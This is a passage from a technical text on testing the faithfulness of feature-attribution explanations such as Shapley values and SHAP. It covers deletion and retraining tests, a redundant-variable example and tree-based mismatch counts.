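| What the test puts in place of the deleted feature | Average score without "male" | Average score without "can lift" |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a random applicant | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Uniform random value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The opposite value | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a random applicant who matches on the other feature | 1.00 | 0.56 |

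The first and last tests support an explanation that gives lifting a much larger contribution, such as the 0.45 against 0.05 from replacing masked features with values from whole records. The other two support the equal contributions from uniform masking. The classifier is the same in all four tests, and each test supports the explanation that masks features the same way the test does.

An explanation with a misleading zero can also pass a deletion test. In the first example of this section, deleting feature 2 lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.25, while deleting feature 1 lowers it only to 0.375. The Shapley values are 0.125 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 1, which ranks the features correctly, so the explanation passes.

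In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid unrealistic inputs by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from every image and retraining the network before measuring its accuracy. Many popular methods of ranking pixels did no better than random choice. But the retrained network can use whatever information remains, so its accuracy doesn't directly measure how much the original network relied on the deleted pixels.

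Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, have a calculation that shows what this does to Shapley values. Their version concerns importance over a whole data set, with $R^2$ as the worth of a set of variables. Three independent variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ add up to the outcome, apart from noise. A fourth variable, $S$, is the same sum with separate noise. A regression on $A$, $B$ and $C$ explains 3/4 of the variance, and adding $S$ contributes nothing. Yet $S$ has the largest Shapley value:

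| Variable | Shapley value | Loss of $R^2$ if the analyst removes it and refits |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ or $C$ | 0.165 each | 0.125 |
| $S$ | 0.255 | 0 |

The high value of $S$ would fail a retraining test, and that would be the correct result if the value were meant to show which variable the analyst can drop. But $S$ alone explains 9/16 of the variance, more than any other variable, which raises its Shapley value. In a second example, the best single predictor gets 0.22, more than the combined value of the two variables that make it redundant, which get 0.09 each. Anyone who selects variables by their Shapley values may therefore keep one that adds nothing and drop one that the model needs.

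### Models with known rules

When researchers know the rule a model is supposed to follow, they can compare an explanation with that rule without retraining or arbitrary deletions. They must still decide what contribution the rule implies for each feature. For the model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, one researcher may take the weights 2 and −3 as the true contributions, and another may take each weight times the feature's distance from its mean. When $x_1$ is at its mean, a Shapley value of 0 for $x_1$ fails the first test and passes the second. A researcher who calculates the "true" contributions by masking builds the explanation's own assumptions into the test.

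Létoffé and colleagues used relevance as the truth in a test that the AAAI conference published in 2025. They took six small decision trees with more than two labels, explained every possible instance with the SHAP tool, and counted a mismatch when an irrelevant feature got a larger contribution, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. They then did the same with the version that only asks whether the label stays the same:

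| Tree | Possible instances | Mismatches with SHAP | Mismatches with the same-label version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| 2b | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 3a | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 3b | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 4a | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| 4b | 24 | 4 | 0 |

That makes 43 mismatches in 112 instances, compared with none. A high rate was to be expected because the trees came from an earlier paper on the failures of SHAP scores. The comparison also changes what is being explained, from the numerical label to whether the label stays the same. The zeros show that this change matters a great deal when labels are categories. They are weaker evidence about classifiers that return probabilities, where analysts normally explain the score for one label.

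Létoffé and colleagues say that a more extensive assessment is unrealistic for now, because it needs exact values, which are feasible to compute only for very simple models. *Verified SHAP* (2026) partly removes this obstacle by providing exact values for neural networks, but researchers have mostly used exact values to measure the error of estimators. An estimator with no error could still give 0 to the feature that halves the score.

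### When methods disagree

Without an agreed truth to check explanations against, researchers can compare the methods with one another. Sarpong and Commey report that an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues, covering six attribution methods on four tasks, found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0. Sarpong and Commey add that researchers using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

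A low correlation does not show that any particular method is wrong. The hired mover's contributions changed with the reference distribution, although every calculation was exact. Part of the disagreement between LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values also comes from differences in the reference, and an analyst can measure how much by giving the methods the same reference cases and the same output to explain. The rest comes from the methods themselves, as when integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ on $(x_1+x_2)^3$.

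Agreement between estimation methods does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling converge on the same values if they estimate the same game, including any misleading zeros.
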